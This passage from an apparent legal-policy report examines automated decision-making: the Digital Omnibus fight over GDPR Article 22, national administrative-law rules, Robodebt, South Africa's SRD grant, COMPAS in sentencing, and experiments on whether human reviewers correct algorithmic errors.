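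EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected to both changes. It argued that the new wording would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services. In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also interpreted the proposal as a move away from a general ban.

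Logically, "only where" and "not unless" allow the same decisions. The Commission's wording would even have removed the old argument that a person has to object before Article 22 protects her. EDRi's complaint about the structure is therefore mostly about how courts would interpret it. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission less strictly.

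The addition about contracts would have changed more. The test in the guidelines is whether a less intrusive method would work, and reading the applications often is one. Under the proposal, the employer could have argued that the recruiter's 50 hours of reading were irrelevant. Under the Commission's explanatory recital, organisations only had to choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, so the test would have compared software only with other software.

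In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026), who supports the reform, called this the Commission's most useful clarification. A human could in theory make almost any decision that software makes. If that alone made automation unnecessary, the contract exception would hardly ever apply. This is a good reason to reject an extreme reading of "necessary", but the guidelines do not adopt that reading, since they accept automation when human sifting is impractical. The Commission could have met the concern by adding a sentence to confirm this, without making the human alternative irrelevant.

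#### The Council's texts

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. The February draft, Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appears to have dropped the rewrite of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In the same month, the EU's data protection authorities published a joint opinion criticising parts of the package. Cyprus, which then chaired the negotiations, took that opinion into account in its second draft. The explanatory note to that draft, Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), stated that the new text preserved both the "prohibition with limited exemptions" and the article's "rights-based nature". The Council thus wanted to keep both the wording that had caused the dispute and the CJEU's answer to it.

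The 21 May draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) accordingly restored the "right not to be subject" and repeated the safeguards of human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision. It kept the Commission's point about contracts only in recital 38, under which an organisation need not show that *only* software could take the decision. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Recital 38 rules out the extreme reading but leaves open whether a practical human alternative still counts, so the employer with 1,000 applications would remain in doubt.

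Industry associations complained in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* that the Council was undermining the ambition of the whole package. Barczentewicz objected that the compromise leaves the EDPB to specify the criteria for decisions under Article 22. This changes less than he suggests, because Article 70 of the GDPR already requires the Board to issue guidelines on those criteria.

The package's less prominent changes to access requests could affect people more than the wording of Article 22. The Commission proposed to let organisations refuse requests from people who abuse them "for purposes other than the protection of their data". People use these requests to get explanations under Article 15. A driver who asks why an app blocked him usually wants his job back, and a company could call that another purpose. The May draft instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention,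 which is better for the driver. But its recital treats a request as abusive if it is made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a company that the driver is suing may try to use that phrase. In November, Turki (2026) reported in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

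#### The position in December 2026

By late June the Council had worked through five compromise texts, according to its draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The member states' ambassadors were due to approve the mandate, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reported that the item was dropped from their agenda and passed to the incoming Irish presidency. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's terms on personal data, AI training and cookies but mentions no change in the Council's approach to Article 22, so the May wording is probably close to what the Council will defend.

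The European Parliament seems likely to take a similar line. Its two responsible committees published a joint draft in June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But *Ranking*, a review of members' positions by the privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. Negotiations between the institutions can begin only once Parliament has settled its position. EU leaders had asked for agreement on the package by the end of 2026. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

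## Decisions by public authorities

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both banks and ministries, but administrative law places further conditions on public authorities that private companies do not have to meet. One reason is that someone the state refuses a welfare grant has nowhere else to apply, whereas someone a bank turns down can try another bank. Another is that the state can fine people, demand money from them and imprison them without their agreement.

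A public authority needs a legal basis for its actions, and only the body to which the law gave the power may decide. It usually has to give reasons, so that the person affected can see which facts and which rule led to the result and a court can check both. Someone must also answer for the decision, in court and ultimately to parliament. Software makes these requirements harder to meet. A statute may give a power to "the minister" without mentioning computers, a model may produce a score without a reason, and an official who can't explain the score may blame the firm that supplied the model.

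### Eleven legal systems compared

*Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026, Italian Journal of Public Law) compares how eight European countries, the EU, the United States and China deal with such decisions. It draws on national reports that answer a common questionnaire about definitions, legal basis, the sectors that use automation, procedure, and who builds the software.

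The project also tested hypothetical cases, which Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* discusses in the concluding chapter. In one, a website tells an applicant that she is not entitled to a bonus and gives no reason. In another, an office refuses a business licence by citing an AI program's "negative opinion" and the public interest. Nearly all the legal systems would treat such decisions as unlawful, because nobody can check a decision without reasons. They differ on whether the authority can repair the defect. English courts may let it add reasons after the applicant has sued, while an Italian court would annul the original refusal even then.

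Few of the legal systems define an automated administrative decision. Spain has a statutory definition, and Germany regulates such decisions without defining them. The others rely on court rulings, as France and Italy mostly do, or on guidance, as the Netherlands and Britain do. Most also lack a general law that authorises public bodies to automate decisions. In Britain, authorities may use software to exercise their ordinary powers unless another rule prevents it.

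Ferrari Zumbini nevertheless finds a shared core of safeguards:

- transparency about the system and the data it uses;
- a chance for the person to take part before the decision;
- intelligible reasons;
- records that allow someone to reconstruct how the system reached its result;
- human supervision.

The agreement is weaker than the list suggests, especially on the last item. British law does not always require a human decision-maker. Dutch law has no general requirement of human supervision, though an authority that must explain its software's reasoning needs staff who understand it. In Austria and Spain, lawyers still disagree about how much supervision is necessary. Reports of this kind are also better evidence of what the law requires than of what officials do. Ferrari Zumbini, for example, says that China's guarantees against public bodies exist only on paper.

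French law imposes the most detailed duty to explain. Under a 2016 law, an authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision, or the decision is void. On request, the authority must also explain how far the algorithm contributed, which data the algorithm processed, and how it weighted them in that person's case. The duty covers algorithms that only contribute to a decision, so an authority cannot avoid it by having an official make the final decision. Spanish courts have moved the law in the same direction. In September 2025 the Supreme Court gave the non-profit organisation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who is eligible for a welfare subsidy.

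### Five national rules

Under Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015, an administrative act is automated if a public body performs it entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, and no civil servant is directly involved. The effect need not be serious, so a decision on a parking permit counts as well as one on a pension. The article's main practical use is to make someone answerable, because before automating, the administration must name the body in charge of the system's specifications, programming and quality control, and the body against which people can appeal.

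The weak point of the definition is the word "directly", because an official who glances at a list of 300 refusals and presses a button is arguably directly involved. Unlike the British rules, Article 41 does not require the involvement to be meaningful.

Germany regulates the same kind of decision more strictly. Since 2017, Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is the freedom to choose between outcomes, such as whether to order an owner to demolish an illegal shed. A margin of assessment is freedom in judging whether a condition is met, such as whether an exam answer is good enough. Even where automation is lawful, the authority must consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the system cannot process. According to Ferrari Zumbini,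 German authorities use full automation very little, though she blames this mainly on slow digitisation.

Austria's signature requirement made automated decisions difficult, because an authorised official has to approve each written decision and the document must carry that official's name. The Constitutional Court has accepted automated decisions provided that a specific law makes the competent authority accountable for them and waives the signature. The federal tax code does this by treating automated decisions as approved by the tax authority. Under such a rule, the Australian Taxation Office could hardly have disowned its letter to Pintarich. However, the Austrian rulings concern programs that follow fixed instructions, and lawyers there are still debating which rules should apply to AI.

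As written, Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 goes further than Germany's. Under Article 14, public bodies may use AI only in an "instrumental and supportive" role, and a person "remains solely responsible" for the decision. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, took a different approach in 2019. In a case about software that assigned teachers to schools, it accepted algorithms even for decisions involving some discretion, provided that the process was transparent and non-discriminatory and let those affected take part. Ferrari Zumbini interprets the new law as effectively ruling out fully automated decisions, but adds that it remains to be seen how authorities will apply it.

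The Italian rule ensures that a named person is answerable, but not that this person has enough time to consider each decision. An official who must confirm 200 AI proposals in an eight-hour day has, on average, 2.4 minutes for each. The law also applies to AI, so a simple program that calculates benefits from fixed rules may fall outside it.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, uses a wider definition. It covers technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, so a department has to comply even if an official makes every final decision. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

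| Level | Likely impact of the decisions | Can software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High; lasting and difficult to reverse | No, a person must make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | No, a person must make the final decision |

The duties to explain decisions and to have experts review the system also increase with the level. The directive therefore comes close to combining a low threshold for being covered with a higher one for the more demanding duties, which the influence tests in Colorado and Australia do not do. Its main weakness is that departments answer the questionnaire themselves, although they have to publish the results. The directive is also an internal government policy, so someone challenging a refusal in court will normally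 have to rely on general administrative law.

The rules treat the licence refusal from the comparison very differently. If the program issued it without an official, the German authority acted unlawfully, because judging the public interest leaves room for assessment. The Italian authority also acted unlawfully. In Spain, the refusal is an automated act, for which a designated body must answer. If an official signed the refusal after reading only the program's opinion, Section 35a and Article 41 probably do not apply, and the Italian authority can say that a person decided. The Canadian directive would apply in both cases. Almost everywhere, the applicant could still challenge the refusal for its lack of reasons.

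### The discretion criterion

Like Germany, the Spanish region of Aragon limits the use of software according to whether a decision involves discretion. Since 2021, it has prohibited automated administrative acts whenever the decision requires subjective criteria.

A legislature that gives officials discretion usually wants somebody to consider circumstances that no rule foresaw, and a program has only the rules or patterns that people have already given it. Even without a special statute, English courts hold that an authority unlawfully "fetters" its discretion if it follows a fixed policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases. When there is no discretion, a program can apply the rule faster and more consistently than clerks can. A test based on discretion is also easier to apply than the influence tests, because a court can mostly rely on the statute and needs no evidence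 about what an official was thinking.

The German objection to automating discretionary decisions is hard to apply because an authority can exercise its discretion in advance. Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a hospital waiting list. Officials used to weigh the patient's age, the severity of the illness and other factors in each case. To automate the list, the authority has to fix the weights, say 60% for severity, 25% for time already waited and 15% for age. The program then only does arithmetic, but the authority has still made the difficult choice, for all patients at once. If the legislature writes those weights into law, the authority has no discretion left and the German objection no longer applies, although the software treats each patient exactly as before.

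Sometimes people make the choice without having the authority to do so. In another of the project's cases, a town asks a company to optimise its bus routes, and the new plan moves a stop by 900 metres. Someone had to weigh a shorter average journey against a longer walk for a few residents, and that person may have been a programmer who did not notice that the question was political. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town should ask for several plans with different weightings and choose between them. This is sensible for a bus network, but an office with 10,000 benefit claims a week cannot make such a choice for each claimant, so it would have to settle the weightings openly beforehand.

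The criterion can also be too strict, because a ban on automating discretion would cover approvals as well as refusals. An applicant who gets a residence permit has little reason to complain that no official considered her case. Norway's immigration directorate lets software approve some applications but never refuse them.

Ferrari Zumbini proposes keeping the old classification and adding a second one that separates human, automated and hybrid decisions. This describes current practice better, since hybrid decisions need their own rules on what the official must explain when she follows or rejects a score. But the hybrid category would include both decisions by an official who studies the file for an hour and decisions by one who copies the recommendation, and the influence tests have not solved the problem of telling them apart.

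### Robodebt and the Australian reform

A rule that leaves no discretion can also be wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax records usually contained only a total for a longer period. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated any difference from the reported income as a possible debt. The agency demanded the money unless the person could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

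Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and received benefits in the second half. She correctly reported earning A$2,000 a fortnight for thirteen fortnights and then nothing for thirteen. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

The Australian government conceded in court in November 2019 that it could not lawfully establish a debt by averaging income. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 found that it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The legal defect was that no statute allowed averaged income to serve as proof of a debt. An official doing the same calculation by hand would also have acted unlawfully. The absence of an official was not itself a defect, because Australian legislation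 already allowed computer programs to make social security decisions.

The discretion criterion would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since the calculation involved no discretion and Parliament had authorised automation in general terms. Robodebt was found unlawful under the ordinary requirement of legal authority, but only after four years. Most people who received a demand had neither the money nor the knowledge to sue.

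In July 2023 an Australian royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government and a body to audit it. The federal government took this up three years later in a reform led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the framework is also one of the government's AI safety priorities. The framework is to cover decisions by public bodies and address their accuracy and fairness, according to *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. It is separate from the transparency rule in Australian privacy law that starts on 10 December.

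An independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill on 7 September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary, describes duties to assess risks, explain decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. The bill would also generally prohibit federal agencies from automating discretionary judgments. That prohibition would do little to prevent another Robodebt. A risk assessment might do more if someone outside the agency read it. Government lawyers warned as early as 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the scheme went ahead.

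### South Africa's social grants

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month. In the High Court's judgment, Twala (2025) describes how the rules tightened in April 2022. People could apply only online, and the agency checked their means against government databases and bank records. If the databases and bank records conflicted, the agency relied on the bank records. Applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal.

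Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. The software cannot account for all of the drop, because the government cut the income threshold from R595 to R350 at the same time. After another lawsuit, the government raised the threshold to R624.

Comparing a person's income with the R624 limit involves no discretion, but someone has to decide what counts as income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that the system counted any bank deposit as income, even though the money might be a loan or belong to someone else. A woman whose cousin lends her R700 for medicine would therefore be over the limit that month. The two organisations that sued, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, also said that the bank check counted money twice when it moved between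 members of a household.

The department defended the check as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing an applicant's means, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The check may have been accurate in that the deposits were real, but the dispute was mostly about whether a deposit shows that someone can support herself, a legal question that more precise bank data cannot resolve.

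Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government in January 2025. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that he found that applicants must be able to apply in person and that one-off payments and gifts do not count as income. He also held the bank and database checks unlawful. The institute's own account, *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (IEJ, 2026), says he found the checks "designed to exclude eligible people", and the headline of *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026) also says he found an ulterior purpose. Such a finding is more serious than one of carelessness and would give the government a strong reason to appeal. In Gaffley's reading of the case, automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves but need monitoring to ensure they respect the constitution.

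The remedy also required the government to let unsuccessful applicants present new evidence on appeal, according to Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025). Without new evidence, an appeal is nearly useless to someone whose bank record is misleading, because reviewing the same record will produce the same answer. The organisations told the appeal court that the agency rejects 99% of appeals and that a third of database results are wrong, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). These are one side's figures. Because the appeal procedure excluded new evidence, it is hard to conclude from a high rejection rate that the first decisions were correct, though they may have been.

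The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for the department and the grants agency said that about 15 million people are on the system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". The concern is reasonable for a monthly check of everyone, which at five minutes per person would take 1.25 million hours, or full-time work for nearly 8,000 people. Human review of disputed cases alone would take much less work. If 2% of the 15 million objected each month and each objection took half an hour, the agency would need around 940 reviewers.

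He accepted that outdated databases can wrongly exclude people, but said that they could appeal and have the information corrected. This is hard to reconcile with the government's concession in the High Court that an appeal could not consider further evidence, unless the agency has since changed its practice. The judges also asked why people too poor to own a phone could not get help at the agency's offices. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the judges had still not ruled by 25 November, when the department told parliament that it could not finish its policy on a permanent basic income until they did.

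### Risk scores in sentencing

In both welfare systems the software produced the result. Judges who use risk scores at sentencing have wide discretion and make the decision themselves, so the rules on full automation do not help the defendant.

The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending by comparing him or her with groups of past offenders. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned this when he sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

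Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that a score based on group data denied him an individual sentence and that the tool took his sex into account. The state supreme court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

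The court did limit how judges may use the score. A judge may consider it, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that the method is secret, that the score describes groups, that no study had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might classify too many minority offenders as high-risk.

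These limits depend heavily on the judge's own account. A judge who has seen a "high risk" score may sincerely believe that five years was always the right sentence, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score to check. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how much to discount the score. France's 1978 law avoided this difficulty by barring judges from basing such decisions on automated profiles, but this also denied them any useful information a good tool might provide.

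Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

### The duty to inquire

British data protection law does not settle how much an official must know about software before relying on it, because the safeguards in Article 22C apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law, the duty to inquire, applies.

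The rule comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, instead of carrying out a plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to follow the plan. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils without their help.

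Huq applies the second part to AI. A recommendation is only as reliable as the system's training data, design and testing. If an authority relies substantially on the recommendation, information about these may become central to whether its decision is rational. The authority must then inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and the more it relies on the system, the more it has to find out.

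Suppose a council buys software that ranks homeless families by urgency, and its developers trained it on data from a city with much lower rents. A housing officer reads each file carefully and has the power to depart from the ranking, but usually follows it. Her involvement is probably meaningful, in which case Article 22C would not protect the families. The decisions could still be unlawful, on Huq's argument, if nobody at the council asked whether the ranking worked for local families.

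Existing case law makes such a claim hard to win. The authority has the main say in what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. A court will not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq points to a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling that helps claimants somewhat. It held that the wider an authority's discretion is, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the ordinary standard is enough and suggests stricter review when AI endangers fundamental rights. Huq replies that the standard can stay the same because what an authority needs to know already depends on the circumstances. Craig's worry seems justified in practice, since a council with a supplier's brochure and one favourable test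 could probably argue that it had acted reasonably.

English courts have already required a similar inquiry under a different duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached equality law because it never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The judges understood why, but did not accept this as an excuse for the police. The *Tameside* duty would extend this kind of inquiry beyond discrimination.

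The duty would be less burdensome than it sounds, because an authority could test a system once and again when the software or the population changes, rather than for each family. Getting the information may be harder. *AI in local decision making*, by Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises councils, warns that an authority may be in difficulty if it cannot explain where key data came from or how good they are. To be able to explain this, a council needs to secure access to the supplier's test results before it signs the contract.

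## Whether human review works as the law assumes

Most rules on automated decisions treat a person's involvement as protection against bad software. The EDPS's *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, describes it as a safeguard that people increasingly consider necessary against risks such as algorithmic bias. In the United States, Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government. Legislators rarely spell out why it should work, but the argument seems to need three premises:

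1. A person who can overrule the software is the one who decides.
2. That person can spot the software's errors.
3. That person has the time to look for errors and the standing to act on them.

Green (2021), a policy researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggested that people cannot do what the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Later experiments support part of this, but they do not show that people simply follow the algorithm.

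### Authority and influence

If a reviewer really makes the decision, the outcome should depend mainly on her judgment. Researchers can test this by changing the software's recommendations and measuring how much people's choices change in response.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to pick job candidates from résumés of comparable quality, with help from simulated AI models, some of which favoured certain races. According to HR Dive, people who worked without AI or with a neutral model chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With a moderately biased model, their preferences matched the model's, and with a severely biased one, they were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. Participants were free to reject the recommendations, yet the model largely determined which group did better.

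*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, explains the design. The researchers first had 528 other people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

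The professionals who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. But even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

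These results are compatible, because a weak but consistent influence can reverse a small gap between groups. Suppose men win 48 of 100 contests against equally good women, and the AI changes the outcome of five contests, all in men's favour. Men then win 53, although the AI did not change the other 95 outcomes. Wilson's participants followed their models much more closely than the JRC's professionals did, perhaps because evenly matched candidates gave them little else to base a choice on. The JRC's professionals could see differences in education, income and interview scores.

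Judges may be harder to sway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, covers the first randomised field trial of a risk assessment tool, which had a sample of 1,891 and produced a null result. The reviewers found no sign in the available evidence that judges over-rely on such tools, but they want longer studies of how often judges override them. These findings offer some reassurance that judges still make the decisions, but no evidence that the tool improved them.

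Human advisers also influence decisions, so some influence from software does not prove that the reviewer has lost control. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) compared the two kinds of advice in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; the last group were civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert about a teacher's performance, and the prediction contradicted other evidence. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the civil servants followed it less. Software can still do more damage than a bad expert because hundreds of offices may rely on the same program.

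### Spotting errors

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these provisions into questions for employers, such as whether the interface reduces automation bias and how the system logs overrides.

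Being aware of the risk may not be enough to keep reviewers from discriminating. The JRC researchers warned the professionals who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the AI still shifted their choices against women and Italians. Everyone who used the generic AI received this warning, so the experiment cannot rule out that it helped somewhat.

Psychologists were studying people's tendency to defer to automation long before current AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation experiment in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 experiment, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice because they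 overlook signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts who will do so. The strength of this tendency seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

The quality of human review also varies between people. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers recorded about them. Sceptics detected errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts relied too much on the AI's suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. The sceptics' advantage would probably shrink with a tool that is rarely wrong,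 because doubting it would mostly lead to needless corrections.

Practice does not necessarily teach people to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to do this, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it. But the same article mentions British child welfare experts who did correct wrong advice.

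*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters, also found a benefit from human review. It scores how fairly different ways of recruiting treat men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters had chosen among them, the score rose to 0.791, close to the 0.813 that recruiters achieved by searching manually. The score measures only gender balance, so it doesn't show whether the recruiters picked the people who would have done the job best.

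Reviewers can also reject good advice. Most of the JRC's professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they overrode it so often that they earned no more than colleagues without one. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits and may have been more alert to discrimination. Across these studies, people mainly struggled to tell good advice from bad.

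### Time and standing

Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through (quoted in Ford School 2025). Beck and colleagues tested a related pressure by making some participants do extra work whenever they corrected the AI. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions.

Offices often create the same pressure by asking staff to justify overriding the algorithm but not agreeing with it, which makes agreement easier. Such a rule looks like a safeguard, and the JRC researchers themselves recommend ways for reviewers to justify overrides. An employer could avoid the pressure by asking for a short reason in every case. At one minute per applicant, this would add six hours and forty minutes for the invented recruiter's 400 applicants.

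A reviewer who finds an error must also be willing to act on it. The JRC team interviewed 13 volunteers from its experiment. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. They also complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out, so they could not judge their own performance or the software's. The sample is small, but the lack of feedback probably affects most recruiters, who never learn how a rejected applicant would have done.

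The law regulates these conditions only loosely. Levitina argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the GDPR makes organisations responsible for meaningful human involvement but sets no requirements for the quality of the human decision. The person affected has to accept whichever reviewer she gets. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's councils, lists controls that an Austrian court counted in an organisation's favour in 2025, including training in independent assessment, routine human scrutiny and record keeping. These controls make good review more likely, but a court can confirm that they exist without knowing how many errors the staff catch.

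### When review adds errors

Suppose a tool decides 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer checks all 100, catches 30% of the errors and overturns 5% of the 90 correct results. She corrects 3 errors and adds 4.5, so the total rises from 10 to 11.5.

She would have to catch more than 45% of the errors for review to reduce the total, because 45% of 10 equals the 4.5 errors she adds. In general, if the tool's error rate is *e*, the reviewer's catch rate is *c* and she wrongly overturns a share *w* of the correct results, the error rate after review is

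*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Review reduces errors only if *c* is greater than *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*. The better the tool, the harder this is to achieve:

| Tool's errors per 100 cases | Errors added at *w* = 5% | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | Impossible |
| 5 | 4.75 | 95% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 30 | 3.5 | About 12% |

A reviewer who rarely overturns correct results can reduce the total number of errors even if she misses most of the tool's mistakes. If a tool made 10 errors in 100 cases and she wrongly overturned 1% of its correct results, she would need to catch just over 9% of its errors to correct more than she introduced.

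Counting errors equally can be misleading. Suppose all 3 corrections reverse wrongful refusals of a benefit, all 4.5 new errors are wrongful payments, and a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a wrongful payment. The review then prevents twice as much harm as it causes (9 units against 4.5), even though it adds more errors than it corrects.

The result also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. If only 20 of the 100 people ask for a review, but they include 8 of the 10 whom the tool got wrong, the same reviewer corrects 2.4 errors and adds 0.6. The total falls from 10 to 8.2, though the other two people with wrong results get no review. Review on request, as in Britain, can therefore reduce errors even where the same person's review of every case would increase them.

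The example also shows why an override rate is weak evidence that review works. The reviewer who checks every case changes 7.5 results in 100, which looks like independent judgment, but 60% of her changes are wrong. The rate is therefore of little use until somebody checks a sample of her overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers with cases that are known to be wrong. An organisation could also include such cases in ordinary work, without telling reviewers, to measure directly the share of errors they catch.

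### Other purposes of review

Human review can serve purposes besides reducing errors. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, links it to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. Someone who loses her benefits may reasonably want an official to listen to her, even if the official is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for a hearing, but it does little to justify having a recruiter confirm 600 rejections without speaking to anyone, since the applicants receive no more attention than they would from the software.

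Accountability also depends on how the review is arranged. A named official gives the person affected someone to question, but an agency can also blame that official for errors she had no realistic chance of finding. This is an example of Green's worry about agencies and vendors avoiding responsibility. The organisation should have to answer for the software and the official's workload as well as for the final decision.

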